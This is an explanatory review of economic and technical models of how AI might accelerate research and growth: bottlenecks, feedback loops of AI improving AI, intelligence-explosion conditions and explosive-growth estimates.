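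Applying the study's estimate to AI is a large extrapolation, because researchers differ from one another far less than a fast AI system might differ from any of them. The harmonic mean may not describe such extreme imbalances. The people on a project also have to work with the methods they know. If AI made thinking almost free, a field could reorganise itself over decades to use more of it, which would make the bottlenecks weaker than the study suggests. On the other hand, a strong researcher can often help a weaker colleague but can't make cells grow faster, so physical work could limit a project more than a weaker colleague does.

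Jones also argues from history, noting that computers have improved some central research tasks almost without limit. He estimates that a large statistical regression would take him a lifetime by hand but takes his computer a minute, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. Telescopes and microscopes improved on the human eye by a similar margin, and astronomers still don't know what dark matter is. Bronwyn Hall writes in her published comments on the paper that computing transformed key tasks in particle physics, but people continued to do a large share of the important ones. Jones adds that new tools can create new tasks for people, so the share of tasks that machines do may rise more slowly than their abilities.

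This history suggests that very good tools for a few tasks have a limited effect. It is weaker evidence that θ is exactly −1, because problems were also getting harder over the same period, which may have hidden a considerable speedup from better tools. Jones also admits that he doesn't know how to measure progress in economics.

He proposes measuring θ directly, by varying how much of each task a research project gets and observing how the result changes. AI benchmarks such as PaperBench could provide the material. PaperBench breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks that researchers can grade separately. In 2025 the best AI system could do 21% of them. That score is now old, but the same breakdown would show which tasks AI can do, at what cost, and how much the failures matter.

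Benchmarks usually report an arithmetic mean, which can be misleading where tasks depend on one another. An AI that scores 100% on nine kinds of task and 10% on the tenth has an arithmetic mean of 91% but a harmonic mean of 53%. In practice, a laboratory would give the tenth task to a person, which would protect the result but leave the person as the bottleneck.

### Pure mathematics and drug development

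Jones's model predicts very different effects in different fields. Pure mathematics consists almost entirely of reasoning, and mathematicians can test ideas without a laboratory. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, makes a similar point about software, where AI can go from an idea to a test and back thousands of times without physical experiments. Drug discovery and chipmaking, however, require physical testing.

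If the tasks that AI can't do make up only 5% of spending on mathematics, AI can speed up the field by at most 400-fold. These tasks might include deciding which problems are worth solving and making sense of the answers. People did much of this work for the AI proofs of 2026. If mathematicians insist on understanding every important proof before they build on it, the share could be much larger. At 20%, the limit falls to 25-fold, which is still far above any past speed-up in mathematics.

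To develop a cancer drug, researchers have to find a mutation that drives the cancer, work out the structure and behaviour of the protein involved, and find a compound that disrupts it without serious side effects. They then test the compound in cells, animals and people. AlphaFold helps with one early part of this work, finding the protein's folded shape. Bazzichi and colleagues report that Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found it increased basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown. But Jones expects nothing like a tenfold increase in the rate of cancer drug discovery, because so many experimental steps come afterwards.

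Evidence from drug companies also suggests that how much AI helps depends on the project and the firm using it. In studies that Bazzichi and colleagues review, AI sped up drug discovery most for drugs of medium novelty, and at firms with enough expertise to reject its false leads. When an AI proposes a thousand compounds, people have to do a lot of work to decide which ones to test.

Human trials are a special problem because money doesn't shorten them much. Suppose a drug takes ten years from the choice of a target to approval, and seven of those years are trials. If AI did all the earlier work instantly, the drug would arrive in seven years, 1.4 times as fast. The company could spend the money it saved on more trials, but a larger budget wouldn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for three years.

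Even if trials stay slow, running more of them at the same time could greatly increase the number of new drugs per year. Jones's formula measures this rate of progress rather than the wait for any particular drug. Parallel trials help much less when researchers need the results of one trial to decide what to try next. If trials take seven years, a decade has room for one complete round of such learning, however many companies take part.

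### Ways around the physical work

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments, equipment and physical labour would slow research, but they give several reasons to expect the effect to be limited. Some of these reasons fit easily into Jones's model.

They argue that AI could make theoretical progress even in experimental fields, reuse existing data, and replace some physical experiments with simulations. Their examples include materials science, robotics and the study of how drugs move through the body. People directed by AI could carry out the remaining experiments at first, and robots could take over later. If they are right, AI can do a larger share of research tasks than it seems, which makes u smaller but doesn't change Jones's formula.

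The share of tasks that AI can do is the input that matters most, because Jones's limits apply only while that share stays the same and rise whenever it grows. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson and others in which runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough. How far u, the share of tasks AI cannot do, can fall will vary by field. A robot can handle samples all night without contaminating them, but it still has to wait for the cells to grow. A simulation of a drug's effects is limited by the biological knowledge behind it, some of which researchers can get only from experiments.

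MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect society to invest far more in equipment and experiments once AI makes cognitive work cheap. In Jones's formula, progress is proportional to the research budget, so tripling the budget would triple the rate of progress, on top of any gain from AI. Research is only about 3% of the economy, which leaves room for such an increase. But Jones's assumption of fixed wages and prices would become less reliable, because laboratories would compete for the same technicians and equipment.

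Their list of AI's special advantages is a weaker answer to Jones. AI researchers could train for the equivalent of a million years on one branch of mathematics, or become expert in many sciences at once. These advantages make AI better at thinking, but the gains from better thinking shrink rapidly when the other tasks stay slow. The gains from the extra tenfold increase in AI effort that MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for physical obstacles shrink in the same way. In Jones's model, no amount of additional thinking can get past the limit set by u.

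MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument about better experiments challenges the formula more directly. They suggest that it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. Jones's formula already allows for abundant thinking, but with a harmonic mean the benefit is small. In the laboratory that splits its time equally between design and testing, even perfect design makes each test only twice as productive. If each of an AI's experiments were worth twenty ordinary ones, either θ would have to be higher than −1 or the formula would be wrong.

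Such gains are plausible where researchers now rely on trial and error, testing hundreds of compounds to find one that works, but less plausible where an experiment has to reveal something nobody could have worked out in advance. Even the best-designed trial needs thousands of patients to detect a side effect that occurs in one patient in a thousand.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's remaining reply is that overall progress is an average across fields, so it can be fast even if medicine stands still. Jones rejects this kind of average. He describes a "double bottleneck", in which slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields then hold back the whole economy. If half of all fields, weighted by importance, become 100 times as fast and the rest don't change, the arithmetic mean rises about 50-fold, but the harmonic mean only doubles.

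The appropriate mean depends on what the progress is for. The arithmetic mean is a reasonable measure of how much people discover, since slow cancer research does not make a new theorem less of an advance. But it is a poor measure of progress in life expectancy. Jones points out that people depend on many organs and that the failure of any one can kill them, so a cure for heart disease adds only a limited number of years if cancer and dementia remain.

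## Whether AI that improves AI sets off runaway progress

Jones's limits on the speed of research rise as AI becomes able to do more of the tasks. Progress in AI could therefore ease bottlenecks in every other field, and AI may soon do most of the work of improving AI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and so on. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

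### Why an explosion does not follow

Whether machines that can design better machines set off runaway progress depends on how much better each new machine is and how long it takes to build. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the successor designs one that is 5% better than itself, and the improvement keeps halving. Every machine designs a better one, but none is ever more than 22% better than the first.

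The idea production function makes the condition for an explosion precise. Let S be the level of AI software, measured so that doubling S lets the same chips do twice as much research. If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, research effort grows in proportion to S. Better software then speeds up progress by adding AI researchers, with a strength of λ. It also slows progress down, with a strength of β, because the easiest discoveries have gone. Writing b for β − λ and leaving out a constant, the formula becomes:

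dS/dt = S^(1−b)

The growth rate of software is therefore S^(−b). As software improves, growth slows if b is positive and accelerates if b is negative. Each doubling of S takes 2^b times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year and b is 0.25, the second takes 14 months and the tenth nearly five years. If b is −0.25, the second takes ten months and the tenth eleven weeks, and infinitely many doublings fit into a little over six years.

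Researchers usually express the same condition as a number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In the formula, r equals λ ÷ β. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, because each doubling of research then more than doubles AI labour, and the next doubling of research requires only a doubling.

### Software, chip design and chip production

AI can improve AI by writing better software, designing better chips or building more chips. In what they call a rough research note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate r for each of these feedback loops.

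The software loop includes better training methods, better data and better ways of using a finished model. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson point out that such gains work on existing hardware, so they don't depend on new factories. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put r for software at around 1 and give about a 50% chance that this loop would be enough to make progress accelerate.

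For chip technology, they start from an r of about 5, based on how much chips have improved for each doubling of research inputs. They lower it to 3 because human thinking makes up only about 60% of those inputs. They double it to 6 because better chips also let developers train more capable models, then reduce it to 4 because easy improvements are running out. Even after a further reduction for physical limits, they expect r to stay comfortably above 1, and give this loop a 65% chance of being strong enough by itself.

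The chip production loop needs robots that can build chip factories. Twice as many robots could build new ones twice as fast, so r is about 1 before counting any improvement in the robots themselves. Scarce raw materials would lower r, although innovation has so far more than made up for such scarcity. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give this loop an 80% chance of acceleration. If the loops work together, their r values add, which raises the chance to 75% for software and chip technology and 90% for all three. These estimates are conditional on AI already doing all the work of improving AI, and they leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

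The feedback loops that look strongest are also the slowest. A software improvement may take months to reach the next model, while a new method of printing chips can take decades to develop. Society would therefore have much more warning of an acceleration that depended on chip factories than of one that happened entirely in software.

### Returns to software research

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that r gets so much attention because, once AI does the research, r determines the kind of growth as well as its pace. The table combines estimates collected by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill with those collected by Tadepalli, whose own estimate is in the last row.

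| Software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Problem-solving programs | 3.5 | – |
| AI models doing fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. The estimates measure only efficiency, or getting the same result with less computing power. Software research also gives models new abilities, so the true returns may be higher.

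Growth in computing power makes the returns look too high. AI companies' computing power grew along with their staff, and researchers used much of it for experiments, so some of the gains that these estimates credit to people may have come from having more chips. If the number of chips stopped growing while the number of AI researchers kept rising, each doubling of effort might achieve less than in the past. After allowing for this, Eth and Davidson consider anything from 0.5 to 2 reasonable for r.

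### Adding up the sectors

Even if the software loop is slightly too weak to accelerate alone, other sectors could make up the difference. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive a condition for explosive growth across a network of sectors. For each sector, they divide the share of research that AI does by a measure of how strongly returns diminish. If the results add up to more than one, growth explodes.

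The strength of diminishing returns is the number of doublings of research effort needed for each doubling of technology. It is 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research. An example shows why AI's share of the research is divided by this number. If AI does 20% of hardware research and the amount of AI labour doubles, research effort rises by a fifth of a doubling, or about 15%. Hardware needs only that much extra effort to double, so it eventually becomes twice as good.

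Progress in any of the sectors adds to AI labour. Better software lets each chip run more AI researchers, and better hardware gives more computing power per dollar. General research makes the economy richer, so there is more money to buy chips. If the original doubling of AI labour leads to more than one further doubling through these routes combined, each round of growth is larger than the last.

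| Research done by AI | Software | Hardware | General research | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All general research, nothing else | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| All software research, nothing else | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 20% of hardware research, nothing else | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 16% of research in every sector | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.01 |
| All software research and 5% elsewhere | 1 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 1.27 |

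Full automation of software research by itself is exactly on the boundary between exponential growth and an explosion. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues put the threshold for equal automation everywhere at 13%, while the three research terms alone give 16%. Most of this gap closes if a fourth term, with a divisor of 1, is added for AI taking over part of ordinary production, which lowers the threshold to just under 14%.

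One objection to such low thresholds is that growth has not exploded, even though machines already account for about a third of US research spending and computers have done much of the work of chip design for decades. One possible answer is that those machines were already contributing during the period that produced the estimates of diminishing returns, so the thresholds would apply to automation beyond what existed then. Even so, it would be unwise to conclude that growth will explode as soon as AI does a fifth of the work at a chip company.

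In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the other sectors produces a singularity, meaning infinite output in the model, within six years. The result depends heavily on the value for software. If each doubling of software took 1.5 doublings of research instead of one, the research terms in the table's last row would add up to only 0.93. The hardware value of 0.2 also may not hold, because it reflects the decades of Moore's law, and chips are now closer to their physical limits.

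The condition also assumes that extra AI labour always raises research effort by the same proportion, however scarce human labour becomes. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that if scarce human labour is a stronger bottleneck than this, growth can still explode provided AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. A forecast then depends on how fast the share of tasks automated is rising as well as how large it is.

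### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues take a more direct approach, which doesn't require AI to do all the research. They ask whether better AI raises research productivity enough to produce the next improvement in AI, even if companies add no people or chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Their calculation has three parts:

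1. In recent years, research inputs and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled annually. A doubling of research effort therefore brings about one doubling of efficiency.
2. A doubling of efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points, judging by how scores have risen with computing power.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to double research effort again, which requires an increase of about 15% per point.

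Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. By this test, switching to the newer model would have to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

The actual gain appears to have been smaller so far. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. If AI had since made researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point would have raised productivity by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If productivity had only doubled, each point would have raised it by 4.4%. Research also speeds up less than its staff do, because it depends on computing power as well as labour.

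But the 9% is an average, and the value of each point probably rose over the period. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. By October 2026, the estimate from Anthropic's staff had tripled. That would pass the 15% threshold if the increase was real and the models gained fewer than about eight points between the two surveys, but the surveys did not cover the same people.

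The threshold is uncertain too. If algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI guesses, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough at 9%. The threshold could also be higher than 15%. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing spent on running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, and if research inputs are growing much faster than they used to, each doubling of effort may bring less progress. The calculation is good evidence that the loop matters, but it can't establish whether AI companies are above or below the threshold.

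Cunningham and colleagues also describe a financial feedback loop in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which produce better AI. This can happen inside a single company long before AI visibly affects GDP, and to some extent already does. They leave this loop out of the calibration, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

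Faster AI research might not make AI better at everything else it does. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones have to improve for AI to keep improving AI. AI could become superhuman at making training runs cheaper while remaining mediocre at running a business, perhaps because there is little data for learning to run one.

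An acceleration in AI research would probably extend to other work that computers can check easily, such as much of mathematics and programming. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI might solve old mathematical puzzles and make breakthroughs in computational chemistry while progress in messier fields remains slow. Progress could also spread further by accident. An AI working only to raise benchmark scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every field.

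Even within AI research, the acceleration may be temporary. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its theoretical maximum, research can at most double its speed. AI tends to help most with improvements that are easy to test, like faster code, and less with new model designs, which may need an expensive training run to test. When the easily tested improvements run out, progress slows unless AI has become good at those that are harder to test.

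The choice of measure can make such a spurt look more dramatic than it is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of the average time a system works between mistakes, which goes to infinity if its reliability on some kind of task rises to 100%. The system has then mastered that kind of task, but it may be no better at anything else. Ord thinks the same applies to METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete half the time. An infinite time horizon would not show that the AI was creative or quick to learn.

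### Chips for experiments

Automated researchers would still have to test their ideas on the same scarce chips that they run on. Experiments took up most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024. If thinking and experiments can't replace each other, a million extra AI researchers would mostly wait for computer time.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* takes this argument furthest. It argues that if chips limit research, a company should use them only for the most promising experiments. The company would then gain nothing from running an AI researcher whose ideas were no better than the best human's. Automated researchers would become valuable once they were better than any person at predicting which experiments would work.

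The argument is right that judgement matters most when experiments are scarce, but it omits other ways ordinary researchers save computing power. They find errors before a run starts, stop failing runs early and learn more from the results of finished ones. AI could help with all of this without having better ideas than the best human, although such savings would eventually run out.

There is little evidence on how far thinking can replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative cost of staff and chips, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

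A limited supply of chips may also reduce the benefit from better algorithms. Gundlach and others found that much algorithmic progress has helped large training runs far more than small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping until companies could carry out larger runs, and a loop that relied on software alone would stall. However, developers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. If chips became scarce, they could look for improvements that work at a fixed size.

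### Research that cannot be divided

Even with plentiful chips, only a limited number of AI researchers can work usefully at the same time, for the reasons Trammell gives in the case of the robot factory. Some AI experiments also have steps that must be done in order. More chips allow more experiments to run side by side, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each one. The researchers also have to learn from one another's results and combine what they find.

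AI teams should be easier to coordinate than human ones. New copies can start with everything an existing copy knows, and they can share code and records of experiments without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can work together. After that, the limit would rise only as fast as the technology for dividing up work improved. He distinguishes three cases:

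- If this technology improves at least as fast as the supply of AI research effort, there is no new limit, and the usual models apply.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but it takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

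Trammell's model weakens the case for an explosion because, even if r is above 1, the outcome also depends on how quickly research teams learn to use more members, which hardly anyone has measured. It doesn't strengthen the case against one, since the software loop also fades in the standard model when r is below 1. Today's limit may not be permanent, because companies are already working on this problem, as Anthropic has done with software for coordinating teams of agents.

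### Two kinds of improvement

Tadepalli distinguishes between the range of research tasks AI can do and how efficiently it does them, which leads to a stricter test for an explosion. With a fixed number of people and chips, both range and efficiency have to improve fast enough. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that people still do hold research back. If it only learns new tasks, the same chips have to cover more work, and the number of AIs doing research doesn't grow.

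Tadepalli calculates a separate value of r for each kind of improvement. For efficiency, he combines four estimates and finds that the computing power needed for a given result falls about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of researchers at leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold. This gives an r of 1.07, which is barely enough for runaway progress.

No one has a complete list of AI research tasks, so he estimates the range of what AI can do from METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Using the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributes slightly less than half of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more computing power. This gives an r of 3.45, well above the threshold, though the 95% range runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

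The second estimate assumes that longer tasks are harder. Deciding what to study might take an experienced researcher an afternoon but still be beyond an AI that can write software for a week. If so, the share of work that only people can do will shrink more slowly than the time horizons imply.

When Tadepalli drew the uncertain values at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges reflect disagreement among published estimates and most of the data describe past AI development. The model also leaves out the need for chips to run experiments and train new models, which would probably make an explosion harder.

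The outcome depends heavily on how quickly efficiency improves, which is poorly known. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency gains, but it occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of improvement would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. AI companies could supply much of that information by publishing how much computing power their newest models needed.

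### Time per cycle

Most of these models treat improvement as continuous, although in practice each AI has to finish its work before its better successor can begin. Ord calls the time taken by one round of improvement the generation time. He proves that progress can reach infinity at a finite date only if this time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

He illustrates this with an old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. On the faster computers they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. These times add up to four years, by which time the speed is infinite. But if every doubling took at least a month, only a limited number would fit into any period, and the speed would stay finite however large the gain in each cycle.

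Ord thinks it very likely that each cycle of improvement has a minimum length. AI could rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but those improvements soon run out unless the model itself gets better, and training a new model takes months. Progress could still be far faster than exponential for a while. In the scenario Ord finds most plausible, growth accelerates as machines replace people and the cycles get shorter, then settles at a new, much faster exponential rate, and finally slows as it approaches some ceiling.

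This makes a literal singularity less likely but doesn't make the process much safer. If software doubled in quality every month, it would improve about 4,000-fold in a year, and the difference between that and faster-than-exponential growth would matter little to most institutions. Ord also points out that models like that of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues measure how much AI labour the available chips can supply, not how intelligent the AI is. He therefore regards them as something of a lower bound, since AIs doing research could also work on making their successors smarter.

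How far progress goes is a separate question from how fast it starts. The laws of physics might set the ceiling, but the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or training data might stop progress much earlier. Even a very fast intelligence explosion could therefore end well short of what is physically possible.

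## How faster invention becomes faster economic growth

New technology raises output only when someone uses it in production, and in most of the economy people still do that work. AI could speed up growth in two ways. It could do research, which would give workers and machines better methods sooner. Together with robots, it could also do the production itself, so that a shortage of workers would no longer limit output. Premise 4, that faster invention raises economic growth, covers only the first.

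*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews economic models of automated production and automated research. It finds that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even if research stayed as it is. Automating research would speed up this transformation but might not cause it alone. Forecasters who treat automated research as the main milestone may therefore see it reached without explosive economic growth.

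### Machines that build machines

In an economy with 100 machines and 100 workers, where every machine needs an operator, a 101st machine adds nothing because nobody is free to run it. Real economies are less rigid, but each extra machine still adds less output than the one before when the number of workers stays the same. So rich countries have needed a steady flow of inventions that make each worker more productive to keep growing.

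Now suppose that the machines run themselves. In a year, each one produces goods worth as much as the machine cost. The economy puts 35% of its output into new machines, and 5% of the old ones wear out. The formula for growth is then:

growth rate = (share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines) − share of machines that wear out

This gives growth of 35% × 1 − 5%, or 30% a year. After ten years there are nearly 1,400 machines, even without any new inventions. Output grows as fast as machines can build more machines, because each new machine is as useful as the last.

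Invention has a more powerful effect in this economy than in one that depends on workers, where a single invention speeds up growth only for a while. If a new design halves the cost of a machine, each dollar of machines produces twice as much, and growth rises permanently from 30% to 65% a year. If inventions keep coming, growth keeps accelerating. Trammell and Korinek give the example of robots that double in number one year and triple the next.

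Explosive growth requires more than machines that run without operators, however. Standard models of the US economy assume that each dollar of capital produces about 40 cents of output a year, that 20% of output is invested, and that 5% of capital wears out each year. If self-running machines were only that productive, the formula would give growth of 3%, the world's current rate. To reach 30% without investing a larger share of output, machines would have to produce 1.75 times their own cost every year, paying for themselves in about seven months.

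The same kind of arithmetic shows why automating research alone may not keep growth accelerating. In the model that Erdil and Besiroglu use, growth keeps accelerating if two elasticities add up to more than 1. The first measures how strongly output responds to machines and anything else that investment can buy. The second measures how strongly technology responds to research effort in the long run, and is about 0.32 for the US economy. If AI does all the research but people still do their usual share of production, the first elasticity is about a third and the total is about 0.65, so growth speeds up but the acceleration fades. If machines can replace people in production too, the first elasticity is close to 1 and the total is about 1.3, which is enough for growth to keep accelerating.

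Automated research could still cause a growth explosion indirectly, by inventing the robots that automate production. Trammell and Korinek think production would eventually be automated even without a sudden advance in AI. In one of their models, the cost of a robot stays the same while wages rise with productivity, so robots eventually become cheaper than workers. The argument requires only that machines able to do all the work can be built at some price, but it does not establish when automation would happen.

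### What sets the speed of an industrial explosion

An industrial explosion would put this model into practice with real robots and factories. Its speed depends heavily on what an artificial worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how cheap one would have to be for the US economy to grow by more than 30% a year without technological progress. In their model, investment pays for artificial workers and their equipment. The table uses their formula, in which the share of output that must be invested is (cost ÷ $150,000)^0.7.

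| Cost of an artificial worker | Share of output invested for 30% growth |
|---|---|
| $5,000 | 9% |
| $15,000 | 20% |
| $30,000 | 32% |
| $60,000 | 53% |
| $150,000 | 100% |

They put the cost at about $15,000, based on the price of computer chips and an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. At that price, an ordinary Western rate of investment is enough, and East Asian countries have invested at far higher rates.

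The estimate covers computing and electricity but not a body. An artificial electrician also needs arms, hands and a battery, and if these brought the total to $60,000, the economy would have to invest more than half its output. The figure for the brain's computing power is also very uncertain, and AI software may be less efficient than the brain. If an artificial worker needed ten times as much computing, growth of 30% would require people to stop consuming altogether. But the model leaves out falling chip prices, which would make the target easier to reach.

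Growth also depends on how long machines take to build. If every machine in the imaginary economy took an extra year, growth would fall from 30% to 23% a year. A two-year delay would reduce it to about 20%, and a five-year delay to about 14%. Delays reduce growth more when the economy is growing faster, because the machines finished today were funded when the economy was much smaller. At 65% growth, a one-year delay would reduce growth by 21 percentage points. Erdil and Besiroglu consider the loss minor in their model, even with delays of a few years. That may be too optimistic for power stations and chip factories, though robots might also learn to build those faster.

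Investment might fall sharply if people preferred to spend their new wealth. Trammell and Korinek find that this would not prevent an acceleration under the usual assumptions about saving, because the return on machines rises with their productivity. A more serious possibility is that robots take over making machines while people remain essential to producing much of what consumers buy. The number of factories could then grow very quickly while consumption grew slowly.

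Energy and materials ultimately limit growth, but Trammell and Korinek do not expect them to stop it in the foreseeable future. Less than 5% of income goes to natural resources, and that share is not rising appreciably. Sunlight brings more than 5,000 times as much energy to the Earth's surface as the world uses. Rare-earth metals occur in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so anyone with enough energy can extract more.

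Even so, with a fixed supply of resources, growth could become much faster without continuing to accelerate. In Trammell and Korinek's model, if resources always earned 5% of income and machines the rest, productivity growth of 1% a year would produce output growth of 20%. If machines earned only a third of income, roughly as they do today, the same productivity growth would produce output growth of 1.5%. In the first case, output growth would keep accelerating only if productivity growth did too.

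This result depends on resources' share staying at 5%. If the economy cannot find substitutes for some resource, that resource takes a growing share of income and eventually slows growth. Rapid growth would also use up the room for expansion quickly. If energy use rose by 30% a year, it would grow 5,000-fold in about 32 years.

### How likely explosive growth is

Davidson based his case for growth above 30% a year partly on history. Growth has accelerated before, as more people produced more ideas and those ideas supported more people, and AI could restore that feedback loop. He also took models that economists had designed to explain recent steady growth and assumed that capital could replace labour. Most of these models then predicted explosive growth, a result that does not depend on uncertain estimates of output in 10,000 BCE.

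The argument from standard models depends entirely on the assumption that capital can replace labour almost everywhere. Davidson concluded that explosive growth this century is plausible but far from certain. He also thought stagnation highly plausible, because slower population growth will mean fewer new researchers. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he tentatively gave explosive growth a 30% chance this century if sufficiently advanced AI is developed.

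Erdil and Besiroglu are more confident. They see about an even chance that widespread automation and then explosive growth will happen by 2100. Their probability of explosive growth given advanced AI must be higher, because this estimate includes the chance that the automation never comes. They count growth as explosive only if output exceeds its previous record by 30% in a year, which excludes recovery from a disaster.

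Two of their arguments for explosive growth are that replacing people with AI would bring increasing returns and that the stock of artificial workers could grow quickly. They add that if AI took over most work within a few years, the jump in output could itself amount to explosive growth, even if growth later fell back.

They weigh these against nine objections, none of which they find decisive. They consider appeals to physical limits weak when critics do not work out how much growth the limits would allow. They also doubt that a preference for human-made goods would prevent explosive growth, because people who raise this objection often underestimate what a fully flexible AI could do. Their remaining doubts concern land, energy and capital that cannot accumulate quickly, the economic value of superhuman abilities, the pace of automation, and regulation, especially its political difficulty.

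Governments could restrict the development or use of AI. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this could prevent a tenfold acceleration, but they think it would usually require lasting global coordination. If a country with 5% of world output allowed full automation and grew by 30% a year, while the rest of the world forbade it and grew by 3%, the country's output would match that of all the others combined within 13 years. Other governments would face great pressure to follow, and falling training costs would make a ban harder to enforce.

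The example assumes that one country could supply the energy, materials and equipment for such growth, which would be hard if other countries restricted exports of chips and machinery. Rules that do not target AI can also slow it down. Many countries, without any treaty, require planning permission, safety tests and professional licences, all of which limit how fast firms can build or reorganise. Such rules are a stronger reason to expect explosive growth to be delayed than to expect it never to happen.

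### Why infinite software would add so little

Economists who expect slower growth generally base their argument on bottlenecks. Aghion, Jones and Jones argued that growth may depend more on tasks that are essential but hard to improve than on what an economy does well. Benjamin Jones applied this idea to research, and Charles Jones, who calls it "weak links", now applies it to the whole economy.

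Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, accept that explosive growth is possible in theory. Among the works that point to it, they cite Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu, and Epoch AI's GATE (2025), a tool for exploring scenarios of AI and automation. They measure how automation has affected growth so far and use the results to forecast its future.

To show how much weak links limit output, Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if the tasks that software now does became infinitely productive. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy. If bottlenecks are as strong as in Benjamin Jones's model of research, the gain is the same as from removing a step that takes 2% of the time, so output rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.98, or about 2%. With the stronger bottlenecks that Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain is less than 1%. Firms could have all the software they wanted, but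 they would still have to build houses, drive lorries and look after patients at the old pace.

The history of computing supports this reasoning. Jones and Tonetti find that the share of US business income going to computers rose to about 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Firms used vastly more computing power, but its price fell so much that they spent a smaller share of their income on it. That would be surprising if computers could easily replace other inputs.

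The same calculation for all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, gives a rise in output of only 18%. But it assumes that nothing else changes, so the people who used to do that work contribute nothing afterwards. If those people could all move to the remaining tasks without loss of productivity, those tasks would get 50% more labour and capital, and output would rise by about 78%. The corresponding gain from software would be about 4% instead of 2%. The actual gains would probably fall between the lower and higher estimates for years, because an accountant cannot become a nurse overnight.

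More importantly, the example covers only tasks that software does today. Limitless software might also include programs that let robots drive lorries and build houses. It would then remove other weak links, and the gain would be far larger than 2%. Jones and Tonetti treat the example as a warm-up for a model in which machines gradually take over more tasks.

### How Jones and Tonetti measured past automation

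In that model, people or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. If firms switch to machines gradually, the switch itself adds nothing to productivity, because the two cost the same at that moment. Productivity rises later because machines keep improving much faster than people do.

To find out how fast this has happened, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines had taken over in each decade. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks for each industry, such as painting a car, that people could in principle do and that already existed in 1950. The tool then estimated how far each task was automated at different dates, and Jones and Tonetti averaged the estimates.

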